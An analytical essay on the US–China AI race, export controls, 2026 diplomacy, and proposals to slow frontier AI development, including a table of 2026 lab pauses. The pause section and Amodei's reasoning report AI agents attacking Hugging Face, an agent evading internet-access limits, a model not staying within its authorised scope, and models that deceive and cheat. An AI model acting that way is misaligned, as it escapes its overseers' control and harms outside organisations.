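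A rival can also respond by stealing the leader's models. If Chinese spies can copy the best one, Beijing has less to fear from the leader's progress and less reason to destroy data centres. The strongest security levels would prevent such theft. They may still be worth having, but a leader that adopts them should expect to defend its power supplies and cooling systems as well as its weights.

Taiwan adds another danger, because TSMC makes most of the best AI chips there. Triolo warns that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI with chips from Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider. Export controls already keep most of those chips from China, so China would lose less AI compute than the United States if the factories stopped. This argument applies only where controls deny a rival something its neighbour makes.

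### Whether a large lead brings a rival to the table

Some supporters of export controls hope the controls will lead to an agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should first build a healthy lead and then use it to set up an international safety regime. The same year, Dario Amodei wrote that democracies should isolate their worst adversaries until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world".

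The bargain can work only if China prefers it to catching up on its own. If China expects to close a six-month lead, it has little reason to make concessions. A lead of several years might give it more reason, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington could gain one without a preventive war, or that it could then intimidate Beijing without unacceptable consequences.

Triolo holds the opposite view, that controls have blocked progress towards a shared safety regime. No set of rules can work worldwide without China, and China has less reason to help a country that is openly trying to slow it down. In the example of the trust dilemma, a country should hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. If controls cut China's confidence in American restraint from 60% to 40%, China would race instead of holding back. This effect could matter more than the months the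 controls add to the lead, but only if China's confidence was already near 50%, and nobody has measured that confidence.

The two views could both be right about different agreements. A hotline for accidents requires little trust, since either side can stop using it at any time. A limit on training would need inspectors, because a side that cheated might gain an irreversible advantage.

### The talks of 2026

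Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says that the new Board of Trade, set up that month, appears to leave advanced chips, AI and export controls outside its remit. By July, the two governments were planning the first AI dialogue under Trump, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). American and Chinese teams then discussed AI during their economic consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

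After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides had not made clear which incidents would qualify or what each would tell the other. In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

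The American lead did not make Trump more interested in a wider agreement. He told reporters after the September summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more, about twice what most measurements show, and said that "when you're leading, you don't open it up", according to CBS News. Aschenbrenner expected the leading country to use its strength to build a safety regime, but it may feel too strong to need one.

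Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators interpreted the American request for talks as a sign that Washington feared losing. If each government thinks the other is negotiating out of weakness, neither has much reason to concede anything.

Trump and Xi went ahead with their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, even though the new rule on remote access took effect that day. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

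This is good evidence that controls don't make all cooperation impossible. Joe Biden and Xi had also agreed in November 2024, two years after the first broad chip controls, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither agreement requires much of either side. The Shenzhen promise seems to allow autonomous weapons once a person has approved an operation, and the Pentagon had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command less than two months earlier. Neither government has described a way to check that the other is complying, and the promise does not limit how either trains its models.

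There is some evidence that the threat of further export controls gives Washington leverage. Garcia Herrero explains Xi's warmth as an effort to prevent them. But Xi has made no visible concession on AI. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, as saying that Beijing's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If China expects to depend less on American chips each year, waiting is a sensible strategy, and Washington's leverage will shrink in the meantime.

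The safety dialogue is a harder test than the summit because the officials are supposed to share working methods. Sharing methods for testing models would require each side to reveal something useful, though little about how it builds its models. The Straits Times reported that the officials had not yet held the first session when Washington issued the November rule.

### Cooperation outside governments

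Researchers and companies can keep working together when their governments quarrel. Triolo describes a closed meeting in Paris in February 2025 at which China presented its AI Safety and Development Institute, a network of organisations that test models and study risks. He feared that American policy would end this kind of exchange.

Zilan Qian, who writes about AI and China, argues that Americans damage contacts with Chinese researchers by describing export controls as "AI safety". Some American researchers assume that Chinese colleagues will want to help with research on the controls. In reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends the label, arguing that risk is lower when fewer countries have powerful AI, but accepts that the controls create winners and losers and make engagement harder. It points out that governments and institutions such as RAND work on controls, while METR and Concordia,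 a Beijing-based safety group, lead the exchanges. Some exchanges on safety frameworks have succeeded while the controls were in force.

The essay compares this combination to nuclear policy, in which countries restrict weapons while cooperating on reactor safety and waste. The comparison leaves out the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states agreed to give up nuclear weapons and were promised access to civilian nuclear technology in return. China has not agreed to the chip controls, and Washington has not offered it a comparable exchange.

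One proposal in the essay comes closer to such a bargain. The United States would stop selling chips to China but let Chinese companies rent plenty of computing power, with checks for dangerous work. The United States would keep some leverage because the supplier could cut off the service. The essay concedes that Beijing would probably find the arrangement condescending. The United States has since moved in the opposite direction by approving sales of H200 chips and restricting rentals abroad.

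## Whether a lead is spent on safety

Chip controls and better security may lengthen a lead, but the extra months make AI safer only if someone chooses to slow down. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be first. He added that speeding up to stay ahead leaves a country less time for care. He expected two evenly matched countries to keep pushing forward unless they saw very strong evidence of danger.

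In its May 2026 essay *2028*, Anthropic says it thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they close the gaps in chip controls and stop distillation. It argues that in a close race, companies feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that Chinese developers already take less care. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. When American testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures show that developers differ, but not that a longer lead would make American companies more careful.

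In its essay, Anthropic asks the US government for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American AI exports. None of these measures would impose safety duties on American companies. In the essay's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing. A country that used its lead to develop AI more cautiously would see that lead shrink. Anthropic proposed binding safety rules a month later, but in a separate document, so a government could adopt the chip policy without the rules.

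Amodei's example uses a quarter of the lead, which is six months if the lead is 24 months but only seven weeks if it is the measured gap of six and a half months.

### A country's lead and a company's lead

The example also treats the leading country as a single developer. In the same interview, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in November 2026 that these companies were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely led Chinese models by more than six to 12 months.

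Suppose company A is six and a half months ahead of the best Chinese developer and six weeks ahead of its American competitor B. Suppose also that the Chinese developer keeps working at its usual pace. The table shows what happens if A alone stops work for three months, and if a law makes both A and B stop for that long.

| Who stops for three months | Delay before an American company reaches the next level | Lead over China that remains | A's position |
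|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.5 months | 5 months | 1.5 months behind B |
| A and B | 3 months | 3.5 months | 1.5 months ahead of B |

If A stops alone for d months and B is g months behind, the American frontier slips by whichever is smaller:

delay = min(d, g)

A can delay the frontier by at most six weeks, however long it waits, because B then takes over. A gives up first place and the country gains little time. When both companies stop, the whole delay comes out of the country's lead, and neither company loses ground to the other. The same problem appears in the formal models, where the closest follower can limit how careful the leader is, whichever country that follower comes from.

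### Law, agreement or dominance

A law can bind every American developer. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this makes competition among Western companies easier to manage than competition with China, because no legislature can bind both countries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the law Anthropic asked for in June 2026. Outside specialists would test the most capable models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

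Legislators can refuse such a law however long the lead is, and a law they do pass can be weak. Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that a reluctant company could evade any requirement for risk reports. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI without mentioning any control over the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules to suit themselves.

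Without a law, the companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but American competition law stands in the way. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains how a court might treat a pact to slow development:

1. The court first decides what kind of agreement it is. Some kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning that the court does not look into their actual effects. They include agreements between competitors whose only purpose is to limit output.
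2. If the court decides that the pact belongs in this category, a safety justification is unlikely to save it.
3. If the limit is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits against the harm to competition.

Companies would run much less risk of breaking competition law if they agreed to fund safety research together while each set its own timetable. But such an agreement wouldn't slow anyone down, because it would leave out the timetable. Existing laws only partly protect joint research, and Amodei has suggested government mediation or waivers from competition law.

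Critics on both the left and the right distrust that request. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's wish for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that limits on development would protect Anthropic from newcomers and from open-weight models. They have a point, because outsiders might not be able to tell whether a pact protects prices or the public. This would be less of a problem if the government set the terms and let outsiders check them.

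Even a legal agreement needs a way to measure progress. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Companies would agree not to go past a set score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, as Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* reports. The usual definition is:

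perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the word or piece of a word that actually came next. A perfect predictor scores 1. OpenAI's published scores fall from 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for its newest models, so they must use another scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. Pachocki concedes that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could stay within the limit and still build more capable models. He named no threshold, and no company has made a binding commitment.

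A developer far enough ahead of everyone else would not need a law or an agreement to stop, because a large g in the formula lets A stop for a long time before anyone replaces it. No company has had such a lead lately. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have pulled away from the rest, but if those two are close to each other, neither can stop for long before the other replaces it.

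Amodei accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he thinks it also gives a company influence. For example, Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example draws others into the race for superintelligence as well as into safer practices, and that by Amodei's own account a company in second place can set an example too.

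### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for building more powerful models, had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge for cases in which it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The pledge would therefore not apply if OpenAI or Google were close behind, even if the United States had a large lead over China.

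Several pauses followed anyway.

| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; the large run resumed on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | A review of safety and security after its own models breached outside organisations in tests | Outside cyber evaluations and the riskier training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks |
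| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got around limits on internet access | All other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Internal tests in which GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The model's planned public release in October | OpenAI shelved the release |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Initial training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

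PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI used the August pause to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Accounts differ on what led to the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to the agent that escaped its internet limits, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. If that model replaced the shelved one, customers waited one or two months longer than planned.

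The four pauses in August and September were mostly to fix problems. OpenAI had lost control of its agents and faced embarrassment and possible legal trouble, so it might well have stopped even without a lead. Anthropic's November decision is closer to what Amodei described in 2025. The company delayed the start of training from November to January to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will join them. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It is also withholding new frontier models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker.

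Six weeks is about a fifth of the measured gap with China, close to the quarter in Amodei's example. But if Anthropic's nearest American competitor is two months behind, six weeks is about 70% of its lead over that company. A delay that looks modest for the country can therefore look "very substantial" to Amodei. The real loss may be smaller, since researchers can keep preparing the model while they wait.

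Other American companies kept going. PYMNTS described Meta as speeding up while OpenAI paused in August. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. These releases show that leading American models kept improving despite one company's restraint, though they don't prove that Google gained from the pauses, since it would probably have released the models whatever its competitors did.

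There is no sign yet that Chinese developers gained ground. Estimates of their lag rose to six or seven months towards the end of 2026, but Anthropic also made distillation harder that autumn, which could hide a small gain. Anthropic's six-week delay to initial training can't have affected any comparison made so far, because such a delay shows up only when the finished model comes out late.

### The proposals to slow down

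In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). This passage calls for the ability to slow down but does not specify when to use it.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models, although he did not ask them to stop training. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of them could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over many of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions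 of dollars in damage.

He had seen little use for a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could now use a pause well. This partly answers the argument that safety work needs advanced models to study.

His plan has three parts:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
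- Companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. Amodei prefers regulation for the rest because it also applies to companies that won't cooperate. Since laws take time, he wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

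Amodei treats the American lead over China as the limit on how much American companies can slow down. If they slow down by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects could move ahead and create a serious danger to national security. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, lists the measures Amodei wants in order to raise this limit: controls on chips and chipmaking machines, an end to smuggling and remote access, and better protection against theft of model weights. Amodei thinks these could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

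The dates don't fit together well. The danger he fears could arrive within a year, before American developers have gained most of the extra lead. He also hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which is longer than the entire American lead by most measurements. If American developers reached a dangerous capability a year later than they otherwise would have, and Chinese developers reached it six and a half months after the original American date, which is their usual lag, China would get there five and a half months before the United States.

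If the American frontier slowed, China would have less to copy and might fall further behind. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind with no American work to follow. That lead might just cover a one-year delay, but not a two-year one. Even one year could be too long, because Chinese companies would keep what they had already learned.

Limiting compute to slow AI development would use up a good part of the American lead over China but probably not all of it, according to ChinaTalk. If American companies gave up half their compute, they would have eight times as much as China instead of 16 times. At 10.8 months of lead for each tenfold difference in compute, this would eventually shorten their lead by just over three months. That is half of the measured lead, but the true lead is about two months longer by ChinaTalk's estimate, because American companies keep their best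 models internal for a while. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might therefore be able to regulate without waiting for an agreement with Beijing.

### The replies

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support, according to Alberto. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). His example shows that a company can delay a release on its own, but the delay need not slow development of the next model.

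President Trump refused, saying that the United States was ahead and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. This was an easy reply to make because Amodei had tied the slowdown to tighter controls on China.

Other critics questioned what Anthropic stood to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* quotes Maya Mikhailov, the head of an AI company, who says that most business customers don't use the newest models. Developers could save billions in training costs by continuing to sell the models they already have. If she is right, supporting a slowdown is weaker evidence that a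 company is making a sacrifice, but companies would also find a slowdown easier to accept.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a lead is worth as much as Amodei thinks. He asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He also sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh them.

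### What has followed since October

Most of the progress has been on evaluators. Anthropic has begun working with them, and the voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September recommends similar steps. By early December OpenAI had announced it would admit some form of embedded evaluator, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Mowshowitz reports elsewhere that the companies have not given evaluators all the access an employee has, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative questions the evaluators' independence, noting that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for the work.

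On 30 November, less than two weeks after he appeared at the Nasdaq exchange ahead of Anthropic's share sale, Amodei published an outline for a federal law. The law would require companies to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards. States could still pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the rules would remain liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

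The outline also includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to help build later ones. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the one before, each 90-day wait sets the company back by 18 days of work at the old pace. If a model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would set the company back by 90 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI contributes little to AI research, and slows developers more as that contribution grows. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

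Amodei also supports three export bills, which Mowshowitz identifies as the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Mowshowitz supports them too, based on what he knows about them. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei considers even a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone.

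### Whether a longer lead leads to more caution

Supporters of a protected lead expect a longer lead to make rules easier to pass, since the warning that China will overtake the United States becomes less convincing. They don't expect companies to become careful just because China is further behind. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is already long enough to allow reasonable precautions, and ChinaTalk's estimates give legislators a reason to agree.

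American politics has so far provided little evidence that a lead will be spent on safety. Trump treats what he sees as a long lead as a reason to keep going, and David Sacks argued for speed both before and after he raised his estimate of the lead. These are only two men, both already opposed to heavy regulation, and less committed politicians may respond differently. But they show that politicians can keep making the race argument as the lead grows, because they can warn about losing a long lead as easily as a short one.

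The timing of the pauses also suggests that visible danger influences a lab's decision to pause more than the size of its lead does. OpenAI stopped part of its training in August, only weeks after some analysts had concluded from Kimi K3 that China had caught up. The July attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI an immediate reason to act. It paused despite its shorter lead, though it might have paused for longer with a bigger one.

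Anthropic asks Congress for a wait of 60 to 90 days before new models help with research, but it is introducing a wait of only 14 days for itself, with an exception for safety work. This difference is the best evidence that companies would use more time if they could all do so together. According to InfoCom, Amodei argues that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would put the public at risk. The extra 46 to 76 days may be roughly the additional delay Anthropic thinks it cannot accept while its American competitors remain free to continue. A longer lead over China would not change that calculation unless it also helped to produce a law.
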